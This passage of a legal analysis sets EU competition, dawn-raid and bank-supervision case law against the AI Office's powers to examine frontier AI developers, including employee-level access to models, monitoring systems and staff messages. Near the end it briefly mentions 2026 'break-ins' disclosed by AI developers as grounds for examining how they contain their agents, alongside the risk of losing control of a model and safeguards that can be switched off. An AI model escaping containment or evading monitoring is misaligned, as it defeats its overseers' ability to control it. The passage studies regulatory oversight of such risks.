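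The General Court weighed Qualcomm's workload against the needs of the investigation. The Commission needed detailed price and cost information to find out whether Qualcomm sold below cost, and the court found that the scale of the task didn't make the request disproportionate. Having to organise the data didn't invalidate the request either, because a company's duty to cooperate can include some work on its own records.

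Qualcomm and HeidelbergCement both received demanding questions at a late stage, but Qualcomm already had a long document explaining what the Commission thought Qualcomm had done. It could compare each question with that explanation.

### Meta: searching executives' documents by keyword

In the Meta case, the Commission asked for documents that it could describe only by the words they might contain. The dispute began in December 2018, when a committee of the UK Parliament published internal Facebook documents. Some appeared to show executives discussing how to use access to Facebook's data as a bargaining tool, or how to restrict competitors' access to it.

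In March 2019 the Commission sent Facebook, now Meta, a decision with more than 100 questions. Meta chose its own search terms to find relevant documents, and its outside lawyers decided which ones to hand over. Alessi (2026) notes in the lecture slides *T-451/20* that the Commission received "only a handful" of documents when it had expected many more.

The Commission then chose the terms itself. In November 2019 it adopted two decisions, one about Facebook's use of data and the other about Facebook Marketplace, its classified ads service. They required Meta to search the documents of 58 people ("custodians"). Meta objected, and the two sides negotiated the terms for months. In May 2020 the Commission replaced both decisions with narrower ones that covered three executives. Under the data decision, Meta risked a penalty of €8 million for each day it failed to comply.

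Sources give different accounts of how much material was involved, partly because they count different things:

- **Search terms:** Meta put the number at 2,500, according to Courthouse News. It is unclear whether this describes the original demand or the narrower one.
- **Documents to review:** Meta had to analyse more than a million documents, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court rules on protection of private data in competition investigations* (2023).
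- **Documents handed over:** Meta said it had provided more than a million since 2019, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *EU court rejects Meta challenge against EU antitrust requests for information*. Alessi gives a figure of almost one million by August 2020.

Meta and the Commission disagreed more about what the numbers meant. Meta said that the overwhelming majority of the documents were irrelevant and that the Commission had known they would be. The Commission answered that it had taken its search terms from Meta's documents and replies, and had already narrowed the request.

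#### Were the reasons clear enough?

Meta first tried the argument that had worked for HeidelbergCement. It said the data decision seemed to cover any use of data, and so permitted an "unfettered, general audit" of its business.

The General Court disagreed, because the Commission had described specific practices. The Commission suspected Meta of making data-sharing deals that strengthened its market power, using products such as the Onavo app to learn about competing services, and restricting competitors' access to its data. The decision also mentioned Meta's possible blocking of references to rival apps and its plan to integrate its messaging services. The Commission didn't have to name every affected competitor or explain exactly how each practice would harm competition.

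The judges did address Meta's fear that the listed practices were only examples, holding that the list was complete. A broader reading would have made the investigation too wide to be lawful. The Commission's decision stood, but only on the understanding that its investigation was limited to those practices.

#### Why everyday phrases passed the test

Meta's main complaint was that the Commission had chosen common phrases, such as "for free", which an executive might write about anything from advertising to lunch. Courthouse News reported that at the 2022 hearing, Meta's lawyers compared the Commission to a fishing trawler "hoovering up the whole seabed".

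The judges went through four of the phrases and found that each one came from an email or internal document connected to the investigation.

| Search term | Where the Commission had found it | What it hoped to find |
|---|---|---|
| "big question" | An email telling staff to deny certain operators access to Facebook's programming interfaces | Replies, and similar decisions to exclude competitors |
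| "for free" | An email about whether app developers should pay for access or share their own data in return | Deals that exchanged access for data |
| "not good for us" | A 2012 email about developers who used Facebook's data without giving any back | Other discussions of such deals |
| "shut down" and variants | Documents about restricting competitors, and an email approving limits on the Vine app | Other restrictions on competitors |

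The General Court found this history sufficient, because someone who had once called a decision to exclude competitors "the big question" might do so again. The Commission could therefore reasonably suppose that searching for the phrase would turn up useful documents. That search covered only two executives and the same years as the investigation.

Meta challenged other search terms mainly because of the documents they returned. Some combined words beginning with "compet" with words beginning with "shar" or "strateg", and returned very large numbers of documents. The judges answered that any keyword search will return irrelevant material, and that nobody can know exactly what it will return before running it. They said a large number of irrelevant results didn't prove that a term had no connection with the suspected infringement.

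#### No assessment of the request as a whole

Meta had offered its examples as illustrations of a general problem, because it thought that challenging every term separately would be unreasonable or even impossible. The General Court refused to assess the request as a whole, because the vagueness of one term did not show whether another was precise enough, and the court could strike out a vague term and leave the rest.

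The refusal hurt Meta badly because EU courts presume that the Commission's acts are valid, so every search term Meta hadn't specifically challenged counted as necessary. Meta named more terms in its second written submission, but the judges rejected those challenges as too late. A company facing thousands of search terms therefore has to identify the ones it objects to, and explain what is wrong with each, in its first application to the court.

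Meta also complained that companies have better protection during an inspection, when officials look through documents on the premises and take only what seems relevant. The judges declined to compare the two procedures, but pointed out that a company answering a request for information can first examine its documents with its lawyers and withhold legally privileged ones. The company can also ask the Commission to return irrelevant documents, and the Commission must consider this if the company gives reasons.

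### The virtual data room

Meta had more success in protecting private information. Some of the executives' documents were unrelated to the business and contained sensitive personal data, and Meta asked the General Court to suspend the Commission's decisions while the case went on.

The court's president temporarily suspended the Commission's request in July 2020. In October the president replaced this general suspension with a narrower one that covered only documents unconnected with Meta's business and containing sensitive personal data. Meta didn't have to hand these over until the Commission had set up a virtual data room, a controlled setting for examining documents before any of them enter the case file. The Commission had proposed a similar arrangement in May.

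The process in the president's order worked as follows:

1. Meta identified the protected documents and sent them to the Commission separately from the others.
2. As few members of the investigation team as possible could examine them, with an equal number of Meta's lawyers present, either in person or online.
3. The officials selected the documents they considered relevant, and Meta's lawyers could comment before these went on the file.
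4. If the two sides still disagreed about a document, Meta could ask a director in the Commission's competition department to resolve the matter.

The Commission formally adopted the procedure in December 2020. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Competition* (2023), Meta could also remove names and other identifying details, but had to supply the full version if the Commission needed it for the investigation.

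The data room let Meta argue about each protected document, but the person who settled disputes worked for the Commission. Officials still saw everything in the room. The procedure mainly limited how many officials read the documents and which documents they could keep.

These limits helped the Commission defeat Meta's claim that the decision infringed the right to private life in Article 7 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The judges accepted that the demand interfered with this right, but found the interference proportionate because of how the data room handled sensitive documents. They didn't decide whether the original decision, which had no data room, was lawful. Meta hadn't handed over any of the protected documents before the Commission changed that decision, so it had nothing to gain from a ruling on it.

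The court rejected Meta's argument that documents mixing business and personal information also needed special treatment. An email that discussed both company strategy and an executive's health, for example, could go to the Commission in the ordinary way rather than through the data room.

A developer that wanted a data room for its source code or training logs could cite this case, but it would need to extend the reasoning, because the judges were protecting people's private lives and those records would mostly contain business secrets.

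### Meta's appeal and the 2026 opinion

Meta appealed both judgments to the Court of Justice. The Court's notice *Appeal brought on 3 August 2023 by Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024) summarises the Marketplace appeal, which includes Meta's strongest argument. Meta argued that if nobody can judge relevance until a company has run the searches, no court can stop an excessive search in advance. It said this would give the Commission a discretion "without limits" and make the requirement of necessity "redundant".

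Advocate General Athanasios Rantos rejected Meta's arguments on 26 February 2026. An advocate general is a member of the Court of Justice who proposes how the judges should decide a case. The opinion isn't binding, but judges usually follow such recommendations (Foo, 2026, *EU court adviser rejects Meta's fight against EU antitrust demands for Facebook data*).

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms Ireland* (2026), Rantos concluded that judges can't assess a request's necessity and proportionality using only quantitative criteria. In his view, the Commission may choose its investigative techniques and doesn't have to show at this stage that each document is relevant. Rantos also agreed that the Commission may obtain mixed documents without a data room, because handling them is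 part of its work and the documents Meta pointed to contained no sensitive data.

The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the appeals as of 6 December 2026. If it follows Rantos, the test from the Qualcomm case will apply to large electronic searches as well as ordinary questions. If it sides with Meta, it could require judges to consider the combined effect of a request, which would make very large demands much easier to challenge.

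### Is the Commission's power almost unlimited?

In these cases, the courts examined the Commission's reasons closely but gave little scrutiny to how much it demanded. HeidelbergCement won because the Commission hadn't explained what it suspected. Qualcomm and Meta lost their challenges to heavy demands that were based on clearer suspicions. As Meta's case shows, a company can get extra protection for a narrow group of sensitive documents but still have to hand over nearly everything else.

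Meta's objection is persuasive on volume. A list of 2,500 search terms could catch most of an executive's email even if each term had some plausible link to the investigation. If judges consider only one term at a time, they may never ask whether the whole search is excessive. They could still ask this under the separate proportionality test, but Qualcomm's defeat suggests that the burden would have to be extreme for a challenge to succeed.

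The objection is weaker when applied to the whole power. The Commission could trace the phrases "big question" and "for free" to particular emails, and a phrase chosen at random would have been much harder to defend. Regulation 1/2003 also requires the Commission to use what it collects only for the purpose for which it was acquired, and its officials to keep professional secrecy. A stricter test would cause a different problem, because investigators can't know in advance which words people used to discuss something they wanted to hide. The obvious alternative is to let the company select the relevant documents, which the Commission had tried with Meta in 2019.

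EU courts could show the AI Office the same leniency if it requested a large set of training logs, most of which would probably be uninteresting. The Office would need to explain what it was looking for and why the logs might contain it. If a developer objected only to the volume of logs, it would be making an argument that the courts have so far rejected.

The comparison isn't exact, because all three companies were suspected of an infringement and the judges could measure each request against that suspicion. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask for information to assess compliance and doesn't expressly require it to suspect a breach first. If the AI Office gave its purpose only as to "assess compliance with the Act", a developer could argue that this was as vague as the reasons in HeidelbergCement. The AI Office would be safer if it named the duty it was checking, such as the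 duty to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and explained what was missing from the developer's earlier answers.

A developer could also argue that the "reasonably suppose" test is too lenient for the AI Act, because Article 78 limits requests for data to what is "strictly necessary". None of the competition cases involved that wording, so they don't show whether judges would examine how much a regulator requests more closely than they did for Meta.

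## When have courts struck down dawn raids?

EU courts examine dawn raids more closely than requests for information. Since 2012 they have annulled all or part of the Commission's inspection decisions in cases brought by cable makers, Deutsche Bahn, French supermarket groups and Michelin. In all but the Deutsche Bahn case, the Commission had ordered a broader raid than its usable evidence justified.

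Courts rarely strike down dawn raids. The Commission has carried out more than 40 since 2015, and companies have challenged only eight of them in court, according to a comparison of recent rulings on the legal site LexBlog.

The Commission can't raid a developer under the AI Act, but these cases may affect whether it can get employee-level access under its 2026 regulation. A developer could argue that an official who browses its systems with a staff account is carrying out an inspection. If a court agreed, the Commission might need much stronger evidence before it could demand that access.

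### Why a raid needs more evidence than a request

A company that refuses to submit to a dawn raid risks a fine under Regulation 1/2003. Officials can search its offices, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations.

The Court of Justice was slow to treat raids on business premises as an intrusion on private life. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), about a raid on a German chemicals company, it held that the right to the inviolability of the home did not extend to business premises, although companies were protected against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. The European Court of Human Rights later began to apply the right to respect for the home to offices, and in *Roquette Frères* (2002) the Court of Justice accepted that the right could cover them. It added that when the Commission asks a national judge to authorise police help, the judge may require the Commission to explain why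 it suspects the company.

Article 7 of the EU Charter now protects this right. Offices still get weaker protection than homes, as Van Bael & Bellis' *ECJ largely confirms EU Commission's dawn raid powers* notes.

EU judges protect companies against arbitrary raids by checking whether the Commission had "sufficiently serious indicia" of an infringement. Indicia are facts that point to an infringement without proving it. In *Arrêt du Tribunal (sixième chambre)* (2025), its judgment on a raid at the energy drink maker Red Bull, the General Court explained that judges assess these facts together because they may reinforce one another. Judges consider only the evidence the Commission had when it ordered the raid.

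If two cement makers raise their prices by the same amount in the same week, that might justify asking both how they set prices. A raid would be much easier to defend if a customer had also reported that the two sales directors met beforehand and given the dates.

The Commission doesn't have to weigh evidence against its suspicions or show the company the evidence it holds. Its decision ordering the raid must state what the Commission suspects and the purpose of the raid, but doesn't have to define the market precisely or say when the suspected infringement took place, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Nexans and Nexans France v Commission* (2014).

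### Nexans and Michelin: evidence for only part of the suspicion

In 2009 the Commission raided the headquarters of Nexans in France and Prysmian in Italy in an investigation involving some 20 power cable makers, according to Jones Day's *European General Court Halts Dawn Raid "Fishing Expeditions"* (2012). The decision addressed to Nexans covered all electric cables and associated material, "including, amongst others", high-voltage underwater cables and some high-voltage underground ones.

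Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission dawn raids* reports that the General Court examined the evidence the Commission had from a leniency application, in which a company confesses to a cartel in the hope of a lower fine. The judges also considered which employees had interested the inspectors. This evidence all pointed to high-voltage underwater and underground cables, so in 2012 the court annulled the decision for all other cables.

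Nexans appealed because it also objected to the geographic scope. The Commission had written that the suspected cartel "probably" had a global reach, which Nexans thought too vague. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2014, reasoning that if the cable makers had divided up customers around the world, documents about a project outside Europe might show how they did it. The Commission could therefore examine such documents, although its suspicion about one type of cable had not entitled it to search for documents about every other type.

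The Michelin case concerned the time period rather than the products. The Commission had no complaint or informant. It began by searching several hundred thousand transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, for two-word phrases. The law firm Goodwin describes one list of nearly 100 phrases about business decisions and another of more than 400 about competitors' behaviour. Tyre makers used these phrases unusually often. Officials then read the flagged passages and found remarks such as "we want to send a signal", which they suspected were a way of coordinating prices in public. The Commission raided Michelin in January 2024.

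In July 2025 the General Court accepted this method. The law firm Ashurst explains that Michelin's innocent explanations for the remarks would matter only if the Commission later tried to punish it. Michelin also argued, as HeidelbergCement had, that the Commission's reasons were vague, but the judges rejected this, according to Hengeler Mueller's *Dawn raids and paper trails*.

The judges annulled the decision for the period before 16 January 2019. The Commission had searched transcripts from those years in the same way but found no suspicious statements. It relied instead on later calls in which executives looked back at how they had dealt with rising raw material costs. The judges held that these remarks about the past did not reveal any exchange of plans for future prices. European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025) reports that the Commission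 therefore cannot use evidence it seized from that period. Michelin said it did not intend to appeal.

In both cases the Commission had a sound reason to raid the company and kept most of what it wanted. But the judges required evidence for each part of its suspicion, which was stricter than they had been about the search terms in the Meta case.

### Deutsche Bahn and the supermarkets: improper preparation

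Courts may strike down a raid even when the Commission had evidence of an infringement, if it obtained that evidence improperly. In March 2011 the Commission raided Deutsche Bahn because it suspected the German railway company of giving its subsidiaries preferential rebates on electricity for trains. Steptoe's *The fine line between fortuitous discovery and fishing expedition* recounts that, before the raid, the Commission told its officials about an unrelated complaint against the company. The officials came back with documents about that complaint, and the Commission used them to order two more raids.

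Officials who accidentally find signs of another infringement may use them to start a new investigation. The Commission argued that it had mentioned the second complaint only as background. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that the briefing had made the first raid irregular, because the officials were "previously in possession of information unrelated to the subject-matter of that inspection", as quoted in the law journal Eurojus. The Court annulled the second and third inspection decisions. The first decision survived because nothing was wrong with the suspicion about electricity.

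The French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché got the dawn raid decisions against them annulled in full. The Commission suspected them of exchanging information about suppliers' discounts and, separately, about their own future commercial strategies (Covington, *General Court partially annuls dawn raid decisions*, 2020). The General Court annulled the part about future strategies for lack of evidence. In March 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the rest.

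The Commission based its case on interviews with the supermarkets' suppliers but did not properly record them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court sets aside in part the judgments of the General Court* (2023). The judges held that the duty to record an interview applies even before an investigation formally opens. Without a reliable record of what the suppliers had said, the Commission had no valid evidence to justify the raids.

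### Symrise and Red Bull: two raids that stood

The General Court has upheld two other recent inspection decisions in full. One, upheld in April 2025, concerned Symrise, a German maker of fragrances and flavourings. Goodwin notes that the Commission had relied partly on a report compiled from publicly available information.

The other was the Red Bull raid of March 2023. The Commission suspected the company of paying shops to stop selling rivals' larger cans, running a campaign to discredit those cans, and agreeing with other producers to limit their sale. The Commission's evidence was 16 documents, beginning with an 80-page complaint from a major competitor. It had questioned the competitor repeatedly and received five more submissions, one of them 270 pages long.

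Red Bull objected that all the Commission's evidence came from a single source with its own interests. In October 2025 the General Court ruled that a coherent written complaint can justify a raid. It also ruled that the Commission did not have to check the complaint with the shops, since one of them might have warned Red Bull. Red Bull itself never saw this evidence, but the court let the company's outside lawyers read a summary after they signed a confidentiality undertaking.

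Red Bull also argued that the Commission should have sent a request for information first. The judges thought it very unlikely that Red Bull would have handed over incriminating documents, partly because the fine for an infringement can be much larger than the fine for a misleading answer. They also said investigative powers would be useless if officials could ask only for documents they could already identify.

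The General Court expressly left open whether the Commission had copied too much data. It held that events after the inspection decision could not make that decision unlawful, even if the review in Brussels was disproportionate. According to LexBlog, officials took five terabytes of data from the premises and asked for another 16.6, which they planned to examine in Brussels over at least six months. Red Bull complained that they had copied files wholesale without sorting them and had refused to disclose their search terms. LexBlog nevertheless reads the judgment as finding such reviews proportionate, and Eun Hye Kim, a competition law academic, told Courthouse News that it could be seen as an effort to "normalize the bulk copying of data".

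Luther's *Durchsuchungen bei Red Bull* notes that the ruling raises the question of how companies can challenge the way officials carry out a raid. A company can contest a final decision that relies on the evidence, or sue for damages, but either may take years. In the supermarket cases, the Court of Justice rejected the argument that these remedies were insufficient, according to White & Case's *The EU Court of Justice annuls the inspection decisions*.

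Red Bull has appealed, again arguing that a single competitor is not a reliable enough source and that the continued inspection was disproportionate. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled as of 6 December 2026.

A second Red Bull case is about who pays the costs of a raid. The Commission may continue a raid at its own offices if doing so intrudes no further on the company's rights and the Commission repays the company's extra costs. EU Law Radar's *Case C-726/26 P, Red Bull v Commission* traces this rule to a 2020 judgment about Nexans. The Commission paid for travel and hotels but not for lawyers. In April 2026 the General Court agreed that Red Bull would probably have needed lawyers anyway, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Antitrust investigations* (2026). Red Bull has appealed against that ruling as well. No EU court appears to have annulled a raid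 so far in 2026.

### Copying everything: the Strasbourg cases

The European Court of Human Rights has dealt more directly with bulk copying. EU judges take its rulings into account when they interpret the Charter, although it is not an EU court. Four of its cases show which safeguards matter.

In *Bernh Larsen Holding v Norway* (2013), tax officials demanded a copy of everything on a server that several companies shared. The companies objected that the server also held employees' private messages and other firms' data. The court accepted that the demand interfered with the companies' rights but found no violation. The companies had received notice well in advance and could attend and complain. The officials had to keep the copy sealed until the complaint was settled, and destroy it after their review. The court also regarded the demand as less serious than a search under criminal law, and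 did not expect tax officials to rely on the companies' view of which files were relevant.

In *Vinci Construction v France* (2015), competition investigators had a judge's permission to search and took entire email accounts, including messages between the companies and their lawyers. The companies could not examine what the investigators were taking or dispute its relevance at the time. They complained to a judge afterwards, but the judge did not examine the documents they objected to. The Strasbourg court found a violation because a judge faced with a specific, reasoned complaint should have examined those documents and, where appropriate, ordered their return.

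In *Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against an inspection of a bakery company by Czech competition officials. The officials had no judge's permission, and no court could properly review afterwards whether the inspection had been necessary or how far it had gone. The lack of permission alone would not have been decisive. Deutsche Bahn also challenged Commission inspections for lacking a judge's permission, but the EU courts rejected this argument because they can review an inspection decision after the raid.

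The most recent case, *Italgomme Pneumatici v Italy* (2025), concerned tax inspections of business premises. Italian law let officials decide almost freely when to inspect and what to demand, and offered companies little effective review. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation and told Italy to change its rules.

The officials in Vinci lost even though they had permission to search, while the Norwegian officials won without it. Under these rulings, officials may copy a great deal if the law limits their discretion and an independent judge can review the specific material in dispute. The Red Bull ruling is in some tension with Vinci, because a company that objects to particular files may have to wait a long time before any EU judge looks at them.

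### Is employee-level access a request or an inspection?

Suppose the AI Office orders a developer to create staff accounts for the Office's officials. Without visiting the developer's offices, the officials could then run experiments on a model, open the systems that monitor it, and search the messages of the team that trained it. No court has decided how much evidence the AI Office would need to issue such an order.

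The Commission would compare a model evaluation to a request rather than a raid. The developer knows about the access in advance and sets up the accounts itself. If it refuses, officials can't log in by force, and the Commission can only fine it. The Norwegian case supports this comparison because the Strasbourg court was more lenient towards an announced demand that officials did not enforce through a criminal search. An evaluation also has a different purpose from a raid. Article 92 lets the AI Office investigate systemic risks, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has followed every rule. If officials first needed evidence of an infringement, they could not examine such a model until something had gone wrong.

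The developer would reply that officials, not the company, choose what to read. Meta's lawyers could check documents before handing them over, but an official with a live account can open a file before any lawyer has seen it. In one respect this is more intrusive than a raid. The company's lawyers can watch inspectors during a raid, but the Commission can order the developer to switch off logging, and the developer might then never learn what officials had opened. The developer could also cite the Red Bull judgment, under which part of the purpose of an inspection is to let officials search for information they can't yet identify. Article 7 of the Charter protects communications as well as premises, so the fact that nobody had entered a building would not help the Commission much.

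The developer's argument is convincing for the team's messages but weak for the model. An official who runs experiments on a model is doing what Article 92 describes and learns little about anyone's private life. Searching a team's messages for something suspicious closely resembles a raid. A court would therefore probably consider what each account gives access to, rather than treat all employee-level access alike.

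If the court treated the access as a request, the AI Office would need a clear purpose and a plausible link between the access and that purpose. For example, if a developer reported that its monitoring covers all internal use of a model, the Office could ask for an account that lets officials count any unmonitored sessions. It would have to give proper reasons, as for any request, but it wouldn't need evidence that the report was false.

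If the court treated it as an inspection, the Office would need facts about this particular developer. A detailed account from an employee, supported by internal documents, could serve the same purpose as the complaint against Red Bull. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 would be strong evidence for examining how those companies contain their agents. Under the reasoning in Nexans, however, they would not justify searching for records about biological weapons. Nor, under Michelin, would they justify searching records from several years earlier unless something pointed to a problem at that time. A warning from the scientific panel would be harder to classify, because it might show that a model is dangerous without suggesting that the developer broke a rule. A court could adapt the standard and ask for serious indicia of a risk.

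The Office would also have to explain why requesting documents was not enough, and the explanations that worked in competition cases would be less persuasive here. The argument that misleading answers carry smaller fines may not apply, because the AI Act appears to set no lower cap for them. In Michelin, the Commission feared that the company would destroy evidence if warned, but a developer that has to set up the accounts always has warning. A better explanation would be that some facts, such as whether a safeguard can be switched off, may be visible only in the running system.

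Even good evidence might not justify searching the messages, because a developer could argue that the Commission had no legal basis to do so without a power of inspection.

A developer would also want the access decision to name the systems officials may open and to provide a way to dispute particular files. If judges followed the Red Bull ruling, a challenge to that decision would not cover what officials later did with their accounts.

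## What can financial supervisors demand without suspecting wrongdoing?

EU law lets bank supervisors inspect a bank that seems to have followed every rule, whereas competition officials need evidence of an infringement before they raid a company. Bank supervisors have to find risks before anyone loses money, and a bank can be in danger without having done anything illegal.

Suppose a bank has lent heavily to shipping companies. Each loan is lawful and every borrower is paying on time, but a fall in freight prices could ruin many of the borrowers at once. If supervisors had to wait for signs of a breach, they might not look at the loans until the bank was close to failing. The law therefore requires banks to hold a licence and to show supervisors their records whenever supervisors need to see them.

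Supervision also changes what "necessary" means. In a banking case, judges compare a demand with the supervisor's task, such as checking whether a bank could absorb its losses on bad loans, rather than with a suspected infringement, as they would in a cartel case. That task is ongoing and broader than any single suspicion, so much more information can be relevant to it. The AI Office has a similar task when it investigates systemic risks under Article 92 of the AI Act, which doesn't require a suspected breach either.

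### The European Central Bank's powers

The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's most important banks since 2014. National authorities supervise the smaller ones, but the ECB may use its investigatory powers on those banks too "at any time". Articles 10 to 13 of Regulation 1024/2013 set out these powers.

Article 10 lets the ECB require all information necessary for its supervisory tasks. It can ask once or require the same figures at regular intervals in a fixed format. It can also question companies that do outsourced work for a bank, and nobody can refuse by citing professional secrecy. Article 91 of the AI Act is narrower, because it covers the developer but not, for example, a separate company that hosts the developer's model.

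Under Article 11, the ECB can examine a bank's records, copy them and require staff to explain them, although a person who faces punishment may have a right to silence. Article 12 also lets the ECB enter the bank's premises. It normally gives at least five working days' notice, but it can arrive unannounced if notice would undermine the inspection.

In some countries the ECB needs a judge's permission to enter premises. Under Article 13, the judge can check that any use of force is not arbitrary or excessive, and can ask why the ECB suspects a breach. Only the EU courts can decide whether the inspection is necessary.

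The ECB faces some limits when it requests information. Article 139 of its framework regulation, as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, requires the ECB to specify what it wants and allow a reasonable time to provide it. The ECB must also first take account of the information national authorities already have.

The ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018), which is not legally binding, says that bank inspectors have the right to read-only access to all relevant IT systems, databases and electronic files. This is similar to the employee-level access in the Commission's 2026 regulation on AI evaluations, except that the AI regulation also covers modifying a model's internal state.

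### PNB Banka: an inspection that needed no suspicion

PNB Banka, a Latvian bank, challenged one of these inspections and lost. Its national supervisor had found that it was repeatedly breaking the limits on lending to a single party. In 2018 the bank and its majority shareholder asked the ECB to intervene, complaining that the supervisor was treating the bank unfairly and accusing the governor of Latvia's central bank of seeking bribes. The ECB saw no sign of unfair treatment, and in early 2019 it decided to carry out its own inspection of the bank.

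The bank called the inspection retaliation. It also argued that the inspection was unnecessary, because the national supervisor already had to approve every loan decision above €50,000 and the bank had always been willing to supply information.

In *PNB Banka v ECB* (2022), the General Court of the European Union rejected all the bank's arguments. The judges accepted that "necessary" includes the ordinary proportionality test but gave the ECB "broad discretion" in applying it. They also held that competition inspections are different because they aim to detect infringements. The ECB inspects banks to verify that they manage their risks soundly and report reliable information, so it doesn't need to suspect a breach.

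The bank's offer to send documents did not persuade the General Court, which reasoned that they would not let the ECB check on the spot whether the information was reliable, or discuss it with the bank's representatives. An AI regulator could make much the same argument about a developer's report on its own tests.

The ECB also had to explain much less than the Commission did in HeidelbergCement. It told PNB Banka by letter that the subject of the inspection was credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay. The judges called this "admittedly summary but sufficiently clear". They noted that the bank knew the background from years of contact with its supervisors, and the chief inspector had explained the details at a meeting before the work began. The bank had no right to a hearing before the decision, because the banking legislation excludes one for investigatory measures.

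The case is a limited precedent for inspections without suspicion because the bank did not dispute the ECB's power to conduct them. The ECB's decision also listed several years of breaches by the bank. The court's reasoning would cover a bank with a clean record, but nobody had argued that it should not.

PNB Banka's appeal mainly concerned its difficulties in being represented by a lawyer of its choice. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Eighth Chamber)* (2025) dismissed the appeal as inadmissible, so the higher court never reviewed what the General Court had said about necessity. By then the bank no longer had a licence. The inspection had ended on 12 August 2019, and three days later the ECB concluded that the bank was failing or likely to fail.

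This is one lower-court ruling about a bank's loans, and it leaves open how judges would treat a demand for a bank's software.

### How supervisors check a bank's risk models

The closest technical comparison to an AI evaluation is the review of the statistical models that banks use to measure risk. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, money that can absorb losses, and riskier loans require more capital. Under the "internal ratings based approach", a bank may use its own models to estimate how likely its borrowers are to default and how much it would lose if they did. A model that makes the loans look safer lets the bank hold less capital, so the bank has a reason to prefer it. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest when they assess how dangerous their own models are.

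A bank needs its supervisor's permission to use such a model. It also needs approval for any "material" change and must give two months' notice of some smaller ones (European Banking Authority [EBA], 2026). The EBA has proposed counting fewer changes as material. Under its draft, a complete redesign would still need approval whatever its effect on the figures, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach*.

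*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* sets out how supervisors must review these models. Supervisors must use some methods when a bank first applies for permission, and may choose whether to use the others.

| What supervisors can examine or do | When they use it | Closest equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, technical documents, minutes and staff interviews | Always, for a first application | Reading the developer's documents and questioning its researchers |
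| The data behind the model | Optional | Examining training data or training logs |
| Repeating the bank's estimates with the bank's data | Optional | Rerunning the developer's safety tests |
| Running new tests on the bank's data, or telling the bank to run them | Optional | Running new experiments on the developer's servers |

A hypothetical bank reports an average default rate of 1% a year. Its documents describe a sensible method and say that the bank removed "unrepresentative" years from the data. The supervisor asks for the full data and finds five ordinary years with a default rate of 1% and two recession years with a rate of 4.5%. The average over all seven years is 2%, so removing the recession years halved the reported rate, which the supervisor could not have learned from the documents alone.

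The regulation makes these checks easier by requiring good records. A bank's documents must be detailed enough for an outsider to understand the model and replicate its development. The bank must keep a register of every version from at least the last three years and store its input data so that someone can repeat its capital calculation. If the bank bought the model from another company, the supervisor must verify that it still has full access to all relevant information.

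These rules are less clear about whether supervisors can demand source code. The methods for reviewing a model's design and estimates include analysing data and reading the documentation of IT systems, but they don't mention taking a copy of the code. The bank's documents only have to refer to the code and tools well enough for an outsider to reproduce the results. If a supervisor couldn't rerun a model without its code, they could probably demand the code under the ECB's general powers, because it would then be necessary for the review. This is an inference from the wording, and it doesn't settle whether the supervisor could keep a copy.

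Supervisors don't need to suspect a breach before using the optional methods. They must choose methods that are "suitable and appropriate" for the bank, taking into account the model's complexity and the importance of the loans it covers. The regulation's introduction also calls for additional tests when supervisors doubt that a bank meets the requirements. An AI regulator could similarly start with documents, ask for data if the documents left doubts, and run its own experiments if the data didn't resolve them.

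The comparison works less well for rebuilding a model. A supervisor can often repeat a bank's estimates with a table of past loans and an ordinary computer, but retraining a frontier model from scratch would cost far too much. An AI regulator could repeat the developer's tests but would have to rely on logs to learn how the developer made the model.

### Trading algorithms and outside experts

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on investment markets, also lets national regulators require a firm to describe its algorithmic trading strategies, the limits on its systems and its main risk controls, and to give details of its testing. Regulators can ask for further information about the trading and the systems at any time.

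The article doesn't require suspicion, but it doesn't mention source code either. A regulator could argue that code is "further information". The firm would probably answer that the description and test records already show whether its controls work. That answer would be less convincing if the algorithm had just behaved in a way the description couldn't explain.

The UK has a different solution for regulators that lack the staff or expertise to examine a firm themselves. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a financial regulator can require a report from a "skilled person", such as an accountant or a technology specialist. The firm may hire the expert with the regulator's approval, or the regulator may appoint the expert itself. The firm pays in both cases.

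The regulator can order a report on anything it could demand information about, so it doesn't have to allege a breach. For example, it could ask an expert to assess whether a bank's new payment system is likely to fail. The expert can work inside the firm and give the regulator the findings, so the government holds fewer sensitive files.

Such a power would suit AI regulation, because the AI Office started with few safety specialists of its own. But an expert who hopes for more work from the industry may hesitate to criticise the firm that is paying. The regulator's control over the appointment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

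### The US plan to inspect trading firms' source code

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, tried and failed to get routine access to source code through a plan called Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020) dates the original proposal to December 2015. Many firms were then trading futures with algorithms, and a faulty algorithm can send thousands of mistaken orders before anyone stops it.

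The CFTC's withdrawn Reg AT proposal would have required brokers, fund operators and other registered firms that used algorithms to keep an archive of their trading code, according to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*. CFTC staff could have inspected the archive without a subpoena, which is a formal demand for evidence that a firm can usually contest by refusing to comply until a court orders it to. Firms would have lost the chance to put their objections to a judge first.

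The plan would also have extended the CFTC's supervision to new firms. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), some traders would have had to register even though they held no customers' money and did not act as intermediaries. The same reform would have required these firms to open their code to inspection.

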